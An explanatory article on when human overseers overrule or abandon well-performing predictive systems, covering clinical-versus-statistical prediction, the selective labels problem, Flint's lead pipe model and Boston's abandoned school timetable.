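# When human overseers override or abandon AI systems that were performing well

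## What counts as overruling a system that performs well

Banks, hospitals, universities and courts use statistical models to forecast individual outcomes, such as whether a borrower will repay, a patient will fall ill, or a defendant will return for trial. Often a person still makes the decision and may go against the forecast, or the organisation may drop the model altogether. Sometimes the model was more accurate than the judgment or method used instead. Flint, Michigan, for instance, stopped using a model to guide its search for lead water pipes, although the model had located lead far more reliably than the approach that replaced it. In other cases the person was right to overrule the model because they had noticed something it had no data on.

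A bank deciding whether to make a loan may use a predictive model, which is a formula fitted to past cases, in this example thousands of earlier loans with known outcomes. The formula uses a new applicant's income, debts and payment history to calculate a risk score, such as an 8% chance of default. The bank also has a policy, such as refusing anyone above 10%, so the system recommends lending to this applicant. A loan officer who refuses the loan may doubt the 8%, which is a disagreement about prediction, or may accept the 8% but think the cut-off is too generous, which is a disagreement about policy. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes the same kind of scores in the work of doctors, admissions officers and judges.

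### Overrides, blanket rules and abandonment

The overseer is the person or body with authority to overrule, limit or stop the system. In the bank this could be the loan officer, the head of lending, the board or a regulator, and they have different powers.

An override is a person's decision, in a single case, to do something other than what the system recommended. For example, the officer turns down the applicant scored at 8%, but the model still scores the next applicant as before.

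Managers can also impose a rule that takes priority over the model's ranking. Suppose the bank has money for 500 loans and has been lending to the applicants with the lowest risk scores. The head of lending then orders every branch to make the same number of loans, whatever the scores. Some applicants with worse scores now get loans ahead of applicants with better ones, even though nobody has looked at an individual applicant and disagreed with the model. A single order like this may change more outcomes than a year of individual overrides.

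Abandonment is an organisation's decision to stop using a system altogether, or to stop letting it guide the work. The second case is included because software can keep running long after people stop acting on its output. The head of lending's rule would amount to abandonment if it covered so much of the lending that the scores no longer affected any decisions.

Researchers have different evidence in each situation. Records of overrides, often thousands of them, include the recommendations that people rejected, so researchers can compare the two. After a blanket rule, the old ranking may still exist, and researchers can then work out whom it would have favoured. Abandoning a system often ends the scoring too, so researchers can only compare the periods before and after, and other things may have changed in between.

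### Yardsticks for performance

Whether a system performs well depends on which errors count. A false positive is a case that the model flags but that would have turned out fine, such as a loan applicant who is refused but would have repaid. A false negative is a case that the model passes but that goes wrong, such as a borrower who defaults. Lowering the cut-off for flagging cases reduces false negatives but increases false positives. The two errors may also hurt different people. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that in lending, false negatives lose the lender money, while false positives mostly harm the applicant.

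Overall accuracy can hide all of this. If 5% of applicants would default, a model that approves everyone is right 95% of the time but useless. The usual measure for inspections and investigations is the hit rate, the share in which people find what they were looking for. It too covers only one kind of error, since the hit rate can be high even when many cases elsewhere are missed.

Whether a system performs well also depends on what it is compared with. For overrides, the natural comparison is with the people it assists, such as whether a model makes fewer errors than loan officers on the same cases. This does not settle whether an override was justified, because a model that makes fewer errors than the average officer across all cases might still make more than a good officer on the few cases where that officer chose to disagree. For abandonment, the relevant comparison is with whatever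 came next. Depending on the replacement, a mediocre model can be well worth keeping and an excellent one may be no loss.

A system can pass both comparisons and still have the wrong target. For example, the data for a model that predicts rearrest count somebody who commits a crime and escapes the police as a success, so the model is partly forecasting police activity. Or the target may be sound but too narrow. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, discusses this as the omitted payoff problem, in which the decision-maker pursues aims that the model does not predict. A sentencing judge usually considers just retribution and deterrence as well as the risk of another offence, so a sentence that looks like an error by the standard of the risk score may not be one. Bail is a cleaner test in places where judges may legally consider only the risk of flight or rearrest.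 *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), a study comparing judges with an algorithm, lists "specifying the scope of payoff functions" among the steps required before prediction can improve decisions.

Whether a system performs well also depends on when it is measured. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, stresses that statistical rules lose accuracy as the population changes. Technology companies constantly retrain their models for this reason, but a medical risk assessment may stay the same for decades even though such tools become ineffective within years. An official who distrusts a model that did well in trials five years ago could be right about how it performs now.

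### The selective labels problem

Even after the target and comparison are settled, the outcomes needed to evaluate a decision may be missing. Bail is the standard example. A judge has to predict whether a defendant would return to court if released. The answer eventually becomes known for defendants the judge releases, but never for those kept in jail, because a prisoner's appearance in court doesn't show what they would have done if free. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, in which outcomes ("labels" in machine learning) exist only for some decisions, and the human decisions being evaluated determine which ones.

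The bail records used in *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) give a sense of how much outcome data can be missing. Judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 15% of those failed to appear in court. Judges set bail for the other 31%. Of that group, 45% eventually got out, and 9% of the whole group failed to appear. Out of 1,000 defendants, about 830 therefore went free at some point and about 130 failed to appear, matching the paper's overall rate of 13%. The other 170 or so stayed in jail, so the records don't show whether they would have appeared. The records alone show only that releasing everyone would have led to a failure rate between 13%, if all 170 had appeared, and about 30%, if none had.

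The gap affects only some disagreements. D'Amour encountered it as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that wanted to automate small loans. When the model would have refused a loan that the loan officers made, its prediction of default was easy to check against the repayment data. There was no such data when the model would have approved a loan that the officers refused.

There is an exact expression for the resulting uncertainty. Count each false negative as costing 1 and each false positive as costing *c*. If the only data come from the human decisions, the difference in total cost per case between the humans and the model can lie anywhere in an interval of width

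(1 + *c*) × (share of cases that the humans refused and the model would have approved).

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and officers refuse 100 whom the model would have approved. If all 100 would have defaulted, the model made 100 errors on them and the officers made none, and if all 100 would have repaid, those counts are reversed. If both kinds of error cost the same, the gap between the model's and the officers' error totals differs by 200 between the two cases, easily enough to change which of them performs better.

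One partial remedy, which Lakkaraju and colleagues call contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, since their outcomes are on record. The algorithm selects the riskiest of them for detention until its release rate falls to that of a stricter judge, and the researcher compares the remaining failures with that judge's. This works only if the judges see a similar mix of cases.

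A randomised trial does better on a slightly different question, which is what effect the model's advice has on people's decisions. D'Amour's article comments on a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for trials in which only some decision-makers see the advice. Random assignment gives both groups the same proportion of people who would repay. If one group's approved loans include 30 more good borrowers, its refusals must contain 30 fewer, so the researcher can infer the difference in unseen errors. This identifies the effect of giving people the advice, but it gives only upper and lower limits on how the model would do alone.

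Some researchers estimate the missing outcomes instead. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) warns that every method for doing so depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

Harsh or cautious overrides are the hardest to grade. If a judge releases somebody against a recommendation to detain, later events show whether that person came back to court, but if the judge detains somebody against a recommendation to release, nobody learns whether that person would have come back. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the same problem arises outside the courts, wherever a decision screens people in or out.

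### Meehl and the broken leg

Researchers were comparing experts with formulas long before machine learning. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. Burgess took 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and previous record, and simply counted how many were favourable in each case. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one offended again; of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. According to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting success and markedly worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided. (These were all men whom the board had let out, so even this early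 study had selective labels.)

The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 comparisons of expert and formula-based predictions in a 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl used "clinical" for any informal judgement a specialist makes in their head, and "statistical" for a fixed procedure based on how often things happened in the past. The formulas did as well as the experts or better, but the claim covered only questions with a short list of possible answers and data that could be recorded in a form a formula can use.

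Meehl also gave the best-known example of a justified exception. An actuarial table puts the chance that a certain Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday at 90%, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table. The broken leg is an example of what is now called private information, meaning relevant facts that are available to the human but not to the model. Such information is the main reason for letting people override models.

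Meehl accepted that clinicians might be good at spotting "broken legs", the exceptional cases in which they should depart from the actuarial table, but he wanted evidence. When a clinician claims that a case is different, somebody should record how often that clinician is right about such claims. A clinician who still does worse than the table on those cases should not depart from it. Exceptions do exist, but this demanding standard requires evidence that a given person can recognise them.

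*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled 136 studies in areas including medical diagnosis, parole, job performance and business failure. On average, the mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate. Grove and Meehl, reporting on the same studies four years earlier, counted a study as decisive if the gap in accuracy was comparable to that between hit rates of 50% and 60%. By that test, 64 studies favoured the mechanical method, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the clinician. Those 8 shared no field, profession or other obvious feature. More experience did not help the clinicians much.

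In most of the studies, the experts had all the information that went into the formula and more, and the formula never had more information than the experts. In a 1943 experiment, college counsellors predicted students' grades from test scores, school records, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview. An equation that used only an aptitude score and high school grades was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

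These results are strong evidence against replacing a good formula with unaided judgement, but weaker evidence against overrides. The meta-analysis compared the clinician's forecasts with the formula's across whole batches of cases. It was not designed to test people who nearly always follow the formula and depart from it only when they see a broken leg.

Recht has a more basic reservation, which is that the formula wins almost by definition. Put everybody with identical recorded data into one group, and let *q* be the share of the group to whom the event happens. With nothing to tell its members apart, a forecaster must give them all the same probability *p*. Now penalise each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not (the Brier score). The average penalty is

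*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. In a group where 30% default, a forecast of 30% costs 0.21 on average and a forecast of 50% costs 0.25. So the best possible forecast is the group's own rate, and past rates are what a statistical formula supplies. Once everyone agrees to judge by averages, and so long as the future resembles the past, the expert can at most draw level.

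The derivation assumes that the forecaster knows only the recorded data, which isn't true in the broken leg case. Recht also objects to judging by averages at all. A doctor or a trial judge may be weighing benefits to the person in front of them that no such score includes. This is another instance of the omitted payoff problem, which better prediction does not remove.

### Algorithm aversion and automation bias

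People can err in two opposite ways when they use a model. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's advice even though it is more accurate than the alternative, as when a clerk ignores a table every Friday that forecasts accurately who will go to the cinema. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when available evidence shows it to be wrong, as when the clerk sees that a man's leg is in a plaster cast and still forecasts that he will go. The term "algorithm aversion" comes from experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015, though Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, trace the study of such resistance back to Meehl.

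Refusing an algorithm's advice is evidence of aversion only if the algorithm has been shown to be the better guide, and showing that raises the same problems of choosing a yardstick and handling missing outcomes. Greater trust in an algorithm is also not always an improvement. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* examined a setting where the model and the people were about equally accurate, and in that setting overconfidence in the algorithm could make forecasts worse.

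Experience seems to make people better at judging a system's advice but also more reluctant to accept it. Allen and Choudhury gave corporate IT support workers a tool that suggested fixes for technical problems, and only those with moderate experience did significantly better with it than without. Novices rejected correct suggestions mostly because they could not judge them. The most experienced workers were best able to catch the tool's mistakes, but they also rejected good advice, partly because they felt more accountable for the consequences of accepting it.

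## Flint, Michigan: a city stops using its lead pipe model

In April 2014 a state-appointed manager switched Flint's tap water from the Detroit system to the Flint River to save money. Officials did not treat the river water properly, so it corroded the city's old pipes and lead got into the water. Much of the lead came from service lines, the pipes that connect each building to the water main. Flint went back to Detroit's water after 18 months, but the pipes were still in the ground. In 2016 the city set up the FAST Start programme to replace service lines made of lead or galvanised steel. Both are hazardous, and official counts of "lead lines" usually include both. Nobody knew which homes had these lines.

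### How the model chose where to dig

Digging up a service line cost about $2,500 if it turned out to be copper and about $5,000 if crews had to replace it. A volunteer team led by Jacob Abernethy of Georgia Tech and Eric Schwartz of the University of Michigan built a model to predict which homes had lead lines. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes how it worked.

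The team started with the city's data on all 55,893 parcels of land, including the age, value and location of each building. The city also had pipe records, on more than 100,000 index cards from the water department's basement and a set of hand-marked maps, but they were unreliable. Crews checked 1,489 homes that the records listed as copper, and about a quarter had some other material in at least part of the line. Of 84 homes listed as lead, 24 had copper throughout.

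The first excavations were also unrepresentative. By late September 2016, crews in the first large phase had found lead at 165 of 171 homes. But officials had picked homes where lead seemed likely or where small children, pregnant women or elderly people lived, and most were in three neighbourhoods. A model trained only on these homes would have predicted far too much lead elsewhere. This is a form of the selective labels problem, because the pipe material was known only where someone had decided to dig.

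The team therefore asked for cheap inspections across the city. A hydrovac truck loosens soil with a jet of water and sucks it up, leaving a small hole beside the kerb through which an inspector can see the pipe. This cost as little as $250, although 20–25% of attempts failed, since the machine cannot get through pavement. Each round of work then had four steps:

1. A classifier called XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, used the property data, old records and water tests to give each home a probability of having a lead line. A second statistical layer adjusted for location, pulling the estimates for precincts with few digs towards the city-wide average.
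2. An inspection rule picked homes for hydrovac. It chose partly at random, but favoured homes whose pipes were hard to predict, because those results would improve the model most.
3. A replacement rule sent the digging crews to the homes with the highest probabilities.
4. The team added the new results to the data and ran the model again.

The inspections could save more than they cost. Suppose 770 of 1,000 homes have lead lines. Sending replacement crews to all 1,000 homes would cost $5,747 per lead line replaced. Checking every home with a hydrovac first, then sending crews only to the 770, would cost $5,325 per line.

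The paper reports that the model's AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, is nearly 0.92. This means that, given a random home with a lead line and a random home without one, the model assigns the higher probability to the home with lead about 92 times in 100. A coin toss would score 0.5. The figure may be slightly too high, since the paper tested the model on a random quarter of the homes already dug, and many of those had neighbours in the training data. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) explains that the team kept whole neighbourhoods apart in testing for this reason.

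Through 2017, crews inspected 8,833 homes and replaced the lines at 6,228 of them, about 70%. Abernethy and colleagues had wide discretion over the hydrovac inspections but write that they had less influence on which homes got new pipes, because those choices were more political. In their simulation, following the algorithm throughout would have cut the share of replacement visits that found no lead from 18.8% to 2%. So even in its good years the city followed the model only loosely, and part of its success came from starting in old neighbourhoods where lead pipes were common.

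### What changed in 2018

In late 2017 Flint's mayor, Karen Weaver, announced a $5 million contract with AECOM, a large engineering firm, to speed up the work. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* gives the fullest account of what followed. Michael McDaniel, a retired general, had run FAST Start until his contract ended in October. AECOM did not sign its contract with the city until 28 December, so the two teams never overlapped.

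According to a court declaration, Schwartz sent five emails to AECOM's project manager, Alan Wong, between January and May 2018, and Wong answered none. Wong said the firm had only a "heat map" of the city, but Schwartz said the researchers had offered their whole database, with a probability for every address. In a letter to the state, Kim (2018), an assistant city attorney, denied that Flint had stopped prioritizing lead and wrote that its consultants had used past finds, the age of nearby water mains and "preliminary information" from the researchers. But Bridge Michigan's *How U-M data nerds helped Flint find homes* reported that the city's own court filings suggested AECOM was not using the model.

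City hall gave orders that would have overruled the model's ranking anyway. Weaver asked AECOM to work in every council ward. Wong said the administration did not want to explain to a councillor why nothing was happening in their district. Later in the year, Weaver decided that crews should dig at every house in the areas they chose, including those the model rated unlikely to have lead. She said residents had been complaining, "You did my neighbor's house and you didn't do mine."

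Digging whole blocks lost much of the model's benefit, because its predictions could differ sharply between neighbouring houses. A map of May 2018 predictions, in a presentation by BlueConduit (2022), the company of the model's developers, shows homes with a 91% chance of a lead or galvanised line beside and across the street from homes with chances of 12% and 14%.

On 22 June 2018 the city suspended hydrovac inspection and went back to open trenches, which it wanted to be at least ten feet long. Some service lines that looked like copper in the small hydrovac hole had turned out to have lead or steel further along, where somebody had once replaced only part of the pipe. The city made the change because it doubted the inspections, which had little to do with the ranking of homes, but the change also ended the supply of cheap data for updating the model.

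These decisions reflected a belief that residents would not accept a computer's predictions. Wong said that if crews skipped a house, the managers would have to tell its owner, "You'll have to trust a computer model," and that people in Flint were not going to do that. Residents had good reason to be wary of official assurances, since officials had dismissed their complaints about foul water during the crisis. The city no longer trusted the state either. Wheeler (2018), the city attorney, cited a new federal report's finding that Michigan's environment department had given Flint wrong instructions about corrosion treatment, and wrote that the city feared it was getting bad advice again.

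### What the 2018 crews found

In 2018, crews had explored 10,531 properties by mid-December and found lead lines at 1,567 of them, a hit rate of 15%. The model's developers expected the Fifth Ward, in the old core of the city, to have the most lead left, with a hit rate of about 80%. Between January and August, crews dug there only 163 times and found lead 156 times. In the Second Ward, on the outskirts, they dug 1,220 times and found lead 46 times.

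If those 1,220 digs had been at homes the model rated 80% likely to have lead lines, they should have found about 976 lead lines (0.8 × 1,220), or 930 more than they did. This assumes that enough such homes were left and that the 80% estimate was accurate. The 2018 results are reassuring about its accuracy, since the actual rate in the Fifth Ward was 96%. If the true rate had been only 70%, the digs would still have found 854.

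Webb and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the results in individual voting precincts. In the five precincts where crews dug most, the predictions implied about 300 lead lines from 1,565 digs, and the crews found about 130. In the five precincts with the highest predictions, between 84% and 93%, crews dug only 74 times and nearly always found lead. The model therefore overestimated lead in precincts that had little and slightly underestimated it in precincts that had a lot. This flaw in the probabilities would not have misled anyone using them to decide where to dig first.

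The fall in the hit rate from 70% to 15% is a less useful comparison than it looks, because the 2018 crews could dig only where earlier crews had not. A fairer yardstick is the share of homes with lead among all those still unchecked at the start of 2018, which is roughly what crews would have found by picking addresses out of a hat. Later counts allow an estimate. EGLE's *Flint water system marks ninth year of compliance* (2025), a statement from Michigan's environment department, reports that by July 2025 crews had replaced nearly 11,000 lines and checked more than 28,000 properties under the legal settlement that governed the work. Taking away what they had done by the end of 2017 gives

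(11,000 − 6,228) ÷ (28,000 − 8,833) = 4,772 ÷ 19,167 ≈ 25%.

At that rate, 10,531 random digs would have found about 2,600 lead lines, roughly 1,000 more than AECOM's crews found.

The subtraction is valid only if the earlier and later counts cover the same properties, and they do not match perfectly. The settlement dates from March 2017, after the first few hundred replacements, though the running totals suggest that later counts include that early work. The pool of eligible homes also changed, from an estimated 28,400 in a 2020 court order to 31,758 in 2023, according to ENR's *Flint, Mich., Agrees to New Deadline for Lead Water Line Replacement*. Readers can repeat the calculation using the figures in that court order, a 2024 count from the City of Flint, and the final count in the city's *Flint Reaches Historic Milestone*.

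| Later count | Properties checked | Lead lines replaced | Implied share with lead at the start of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 26,106 | 9,736 | 20% |
| 2024 | 29,777 | 10,529 | 21% |
| July 2025 | over 28,000 | nearly 11,000 | 25% |
| August 2026 | about 31,930 | 11,600 | 23% |

The last row leaves out 1,380 lines that the city disconnected without replacing. If all of them were lead, the share would be 29%. Every version of the share is above 15%, so the 2018 programme very probably did worse than chance. An analysis submitted to the court at the time reached the same conclusion, according to Water Online's *Flint Returns To Machine Learning Solution For Lead Line Replacement* (2019).

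The order to work in every ward cannot explain this by itself. Crews dug 3,774 times between January and August, so an equal split among ten areas would have meant about 377 digs in each. The Fifth Ward got less than half that number, and the Second Ward got more than three times as many. The city could also have kept crews visible in every ward while still sending them to the homes most likely to have lead pipes.

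### The city's reasons

Some of the fall was unavoidable. McDaniel's crews had worked in the areas with the most lead, so whoever came next would have had a lower hit rate, with or without a model. But plenty of likely homes remained, as the Fifth Ward showed. When the city returned to the model in 2019, the hit rate went back up to 70%, even though there were still fewer lead lines left to find. That figure comes from BlueConduit's *Flint replaces more lead pipes using predictive model, researchers say* (2019), which summarises a local newspaper report. The people who publish these comparisons have an interest in the model looking good, but the excavation results come from public records that the lawsuit forced the city to produce.

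The city had also received bad estimates of how much lead there was. In late 2016 the model's developers estimated that between 20,600 and 37,100 lines needed replacing, largely because the early digs had been in areas with so much lead. The final number was about 11,600. Flint Journal's *Flint Estimates 14,000 Lead Water Service Lines* (2018) reported that as late as May 2018 the city thought 14,000 were still in the ground, when the true figure was probably under 5,000. Anyone who believed the higher number would have expected to find lead at most unchecked homes, so the order of digging would hardly have mattered. Digging widely in the spring of 2018 was therefore more defensible than it seems in hindsight. It was much harder to defend by August, when crews had found 46 lead lines in 1,220 digs in the Second Ward.

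The argument about hydrovac inspection is harder to settle because the city was right that the method missed some lead. Weaver (2018) told the state that crews had found six spliced lines that year, three by hydrovac and three by open trench, and that the sides of hydrovac holes often collapsed over the pipe. By November, the number of spliced lines found had risen to seven. Kuhl (2018), an assistant attorney general for Michigan, replied that seven out of 8,420 excavations was not a significant threat to public health, that a ten-foot trench would still miss splices further along, and that a hydrovac could dig ten feet for less money.

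A rough calculation favours the state. At 2018 prices, an open trench cost about $2,250 more than a hydrovac hole at each home that turned out to have copper, and about 85% of that year's homes did. Over 8,420 homes, that comes to about $16 million, or more than $2 million for each of the seven splices counted. Seven was surely an undercount. One plumber on the programme reported at least a dozen, and inspectors had managed to check inside only 189 of the 873 homes where the hydrovac had found copper on both sides of the kerb. But even if there were ten times as many splices, each would have cost over $200,000 to find, enough to replace dozens of ordinary lead lines.

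The mayor most wanted to give people certainty. "You get a 100 percent guarantee and that's what we're worth," Weaver told Alexis Madrigal, the *Atlantic* journalist who wrote the article in Route Fifty. A hit rate counts every copper pipe as a failure, but a family that has feared its tap water for years gains something from seeing the copper, so this is another case of the omitted payoff problem. Wanting certainty is a good reason to check every home eventually, but a weak reason to check the unlikely ones first. Checking those homes early gave people with copper lines peace of mind sooner but made people with lead lines, who had more to lose, wait longer. In Michigan Public's *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues*, Schwartz applauded the plan to check every line and argued only that the homes most likely to have lead should come first.

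The plan to dig everywhere also complicates the usual claims about wasted money. Webb and colleagues give the cost of replacing *N* lead lines at hit rate *r* as

*N* × $5,000 + *N* × (1/*r* − 1) × $3,000,

where $3,000 is the price of a dig that finds copper (slightly more than in the 2018 paper). At a 70% hit rate each replaced line costs about $6,300, and at 15% it costs $22,000. Water Online puts the bill for digging up and reburying copper at $19.4 million. But if crews were going to open up every yard in the end, the city would have paid for most of those digs anyway, and the bad ordering mainly cost time.

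In 2018, however, nobody could be sure that the crews would get to every yard. The settlement at first required excavations at only 18,000 homes, and it capped state funding at $97 million. By the end of the year the city had dug at more than 18,000 homes, and roughly 3,000 lead lines were still in the ground. Weaver could truthfully say that the programme was ahead of schedule, because the schedule measured excavations rather than lead pipes, which were what the plaintiffs in the lawsuit counted. One of those plaintiffs, the Natural Resources Defense Council, complained in its December 2018 statement *City Misleads Flint Residents* that the mayor was publicising the number of excavations when more than 80% of that year's had found copper.

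It is difficult to say how much the delay harmed anyone's health. Official tests had put lead in Flint's water below the federal action level since July 2016, and *Efficacy of corrosion control and pipe replacement in reducing citywide lead exposure* (Roy and Edwards, 2020) credits better water treatment as well as pipe removal. A home with a lead line was therefore probably much safer in 2018 than in 2015. The official readings deserve some caution, though, because a federal court found in 2020 that the city had not taken enough samples from high-risk homes in three successive test periods.

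### What a probability cut-off would have left in the ground

The city could have spent less by stopping digging once the remaining homes fell below some probability of having lead, but it would have left some lead lines in the ground. Crews replaced roughly 500 more lead lines after the settlement work ended in 2025, though that is not necessarily the number the cheaper plan would have missed.

The model had not rated those 500 lines too low. EGLE described the lines still to be replaced in 2025 as ones whose owners had opted out or that were found in the city's inventory of its pipes. Inside Climate News' *Flint Completes Required Lead Pipe Replacements* explains that the settlement left out vacant homes and let owners refuse. As early as May 2024, NRDC's *Fixing Flint* counted more than 300 addresses where the city knew of a lead line but had not replaced it. The city still had to get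 the work done at those addresses, and better predictions would not have helped.

The model's test results give a more relevant, if rough, answer. At the cut-off Abernethy and colleagues used in testing, the model caught 97% of the lead lines and wrongly flagged 27% of the safe ones. (One passage of the paper swaps the 3% and 27% error rates, but that does not fit the other results.) Applied to the final citywide counts, those rates mean that a cut-off would have left about 350 of the 11,600 lead lines in the ground and spared crews about 13,800 of the 18,950 digs that found copper.

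Whether that is worthwhile depends heavily on the cost of each inspection. At $2,500 a dig, checking the 13,800 unlikely homes would cost about $35 million, or $100,000 for each extra lead line found. By hydrovac, at $250, it would cost about $3.5 million, or $10,000 for each. The city gave up hydrovac inspections for the sake of certainty, but their lower cost was what made it affordable to check every home. These figures could be far off for the city as a whole, since the test homes came from the early digs, where lead was much more common. The Second Ward gives a cruder check. If the city had skipped those 1,220 homes as unlikely to have lead, 46 of them would have kept their lead lines.

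The question reached the court in 2020. Flint now wanted to skip nearly all of 180 homes in two neighbourhoods, University Park and Smith Village, because most were fairly new and it thought lead very unlikely. The model predicted lead or galvanised lines at 48 of them, and three of eight earlier digs there had found such lines. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020), the judge told the city to dig. The judge wrote that the likelihood of finding lead "addresses only the question of priority" and did not excuse the city from work it had promised to do.

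### The model's return and the end of the work

The lawsuit behind that order also brought the model back. NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri* traces the case from January 2016, when a group of local pastors, a resident and two national organisations sued the city and state officials over the water. The settlement of March 2017 required Michigan to pay up to $97 million to replace pipes and let a federal court enforce the terms. The plaintiffs could therefore demand excavation data when the hit rate fell in 2018, and they asked Schwartz's team to analyse it. Without the lawsuit, the city might never have had to compare its results with the predictions it had set aside.

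The state used money to put pressure on Flint. On 1 November 2018 its lawyers accused the city of deciding to stop prioritizing homes where it expected to find lead. They also said that the settlement obliged Michigan to pay only for holes exposing "several inches" of pipe, which ruled out paying for ten-foot trenches. In the City of Flint's *State Refuses to Uphold Terms of Settlement Agreement, Mayor Weaver Responds*, the mayor described the city's position as "putting people over profit". Kuhl answered that the state had nothing to gain, because any of the $97 million left over would still go to Flint, and threatened to go to court if the city did not agree on priorities soon.

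In February 2019 the city agreed to use the model again. Under the terms described in NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*, the researchers would list up to 5,200 addresses with the highest probabilities, crews would finish those before digging anywhere else, with few exceptions, and the city would report its progress every month. The list the court adopted in March had about 4,000 homes. NRDC's *Settlement Agreement in Safe Water Lawsuit Amended to Improve Lead Pipe Removal* (2019) told residents that crews would go on to all the remaining homes afterwards, so the model now determined only the order of the work. AECOM's project manager had assumed in 2018 that residents would not trust a computer model. In 2020 the plaintiffs and the researchers put the predictions on a public map where residents could look up their address.

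The recovery was smaller than the 70% figure suggests. By March 2019, crews had dug at about 21,000 homes and replaced about 8,000 lines. By October 2020, the totals were 26,106 and 9,736. Between those dates, crews therefore replaced about 1,700 lead lines in 5,100 digs, or 34%. The 70% must describe an early period, when crews were digging at the addresses most likely to have lead lines. The 34% also includes homes that were never on the priority list, and it is still more than twice the 2018 rate.

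Route Fifty suggested that continuing as in 2017 might have removed nearly all the remaining lead lines during 2018. This was arithmetically possible, since about 4,800 lead lines remained and crews dug more than 10,000 times, but later events make it look optimistic. After the city went back to the model, the work still took over six more years, and the bad choices of 2018 account for only part of the delay. The pandemic interrupted the work, some owners refused or could not be found, and the city kept missing deadlines and fell behind on repairing the yards and pavements it had dug up. In March 2024 the court held Flint in contempt for missing its milestones, and the state then took over the remaining work.

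In the summer of 2025, crews finished the replacements required by the settlement. They removed the last known active lead line on 31 July 2026, and the whole effort cost roughly $140 million, according to EGLE's *Governor Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon and state officials mark milestone* (2026). Of about 31,930 addresses, 11,600 had their lines replaced, 18,950 had copper throughout, and the city cut and capped the pipe at the other 1,380. Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026) reports that on 31 July crews also cut off the water to the last property whose owner would not allow an inspection.

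## Public systems dropped after protest or fairness complaints

Crews in Flint eventually dug up nearly every pipe, so anyone can check the model's predictions against what was in the ground. Few other governments that dropped a system have left such clear evidence of how well it worked. Boston gave up a new school timetable 16 days after approving it, and Oregon stopped using a tool that scored reports of child abuse soon after bad press about a similar one in Pennsylvania. Either may have given up a useful system. Illinois, Los Angeles and Amsterdam also dropped systems, but there is stronger evidence that those systems did not work.

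### Boston's school timetable

In 2017, Boston's 125 public schools started at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 so that each bus could serve several of them. About 74% of high school students started before 8 a.m., which paediatricians consider too early for teenagers, and 33% of elementary school students finished after 4 p.m., when it could be getting dark. Most parents wanted school to start between 8 and 9. Scharfenberg reported in *Computers Can Solve Your Problem. You May Not Like The Answer* that schools in whiter, better-off parts of the city were more likely to start then.

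Boston Public Schools had wanted for decades to change its schools' start times, but changing one school's start time affects the buses of several others, and nobody could work out what the alternatives would cost. In the winter of 2016, the district launched a public competition for better bus routes. Dimitris Bertsimas, a professor at MIT, and the doctoral students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin won. Their program assigned students to stops, joined the stops into routes and gave each route a bus. They also built a model, described in *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, that chose start times for all the schools at once.

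The timetable model was an optimiser, a program that searches possible plans for the one that scores best on a set of stated aims. It made no forecast that could later be checked, so its plan could only be as good as those aims. The district wanted high schools to start later, young children to get home before dark, and students of all races to have an equal chance of a good start time. It also wanted to protect special education and to spend no more on buses, and preferably less.

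The plan did very well by these standards. Only 6% of high school students would start before 8 a.m., only 15% of elementary students would finish after 4 p.m., and the district would save $12 million a year. The plan would also spread the good start times more evenly among racial groups. Under the old timetable, a start between 8 and 9 was the most common only among white students, and just 39% of them had one. Under the plan, about 54% of students in every major racial group would have one, according to *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review.

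The plan changed the start time at about 105 of the 125 schools, with a median change of an hour. At 17 elementary schools the change was two hours or more, according to the office of Michelle Wu, the city council president. Some children would go from starting at 9:30 to starting at 7:15.

The Boston School Committee approved the new policy on 6 December 2017 for the following autumn. Parents soon packed a committee meeting, carrying signs such as "Families over algorithms", and nearly 9,000 people signed a petition. On 15 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, still called the policy sound and promised ten public meetings. A week later he withdrew it, writing that the changes "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", as WGBH reported. The episode later contributed to Chang's resignation.

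On one view, Boston lost a good plan because the people who benefited from the old timetable protested loudest. Joi Ito of MIT's Media Lab had co-signed a newspaper article against the changes, but he had second thoughts after meeting the team behind them. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he recalls seeing a photograph of the protesters, who were nearly all white, although only about 15% of families in the school system are. He came to think that the plan was better for most people, and that the families who would have gained from it had probably paid less attention.

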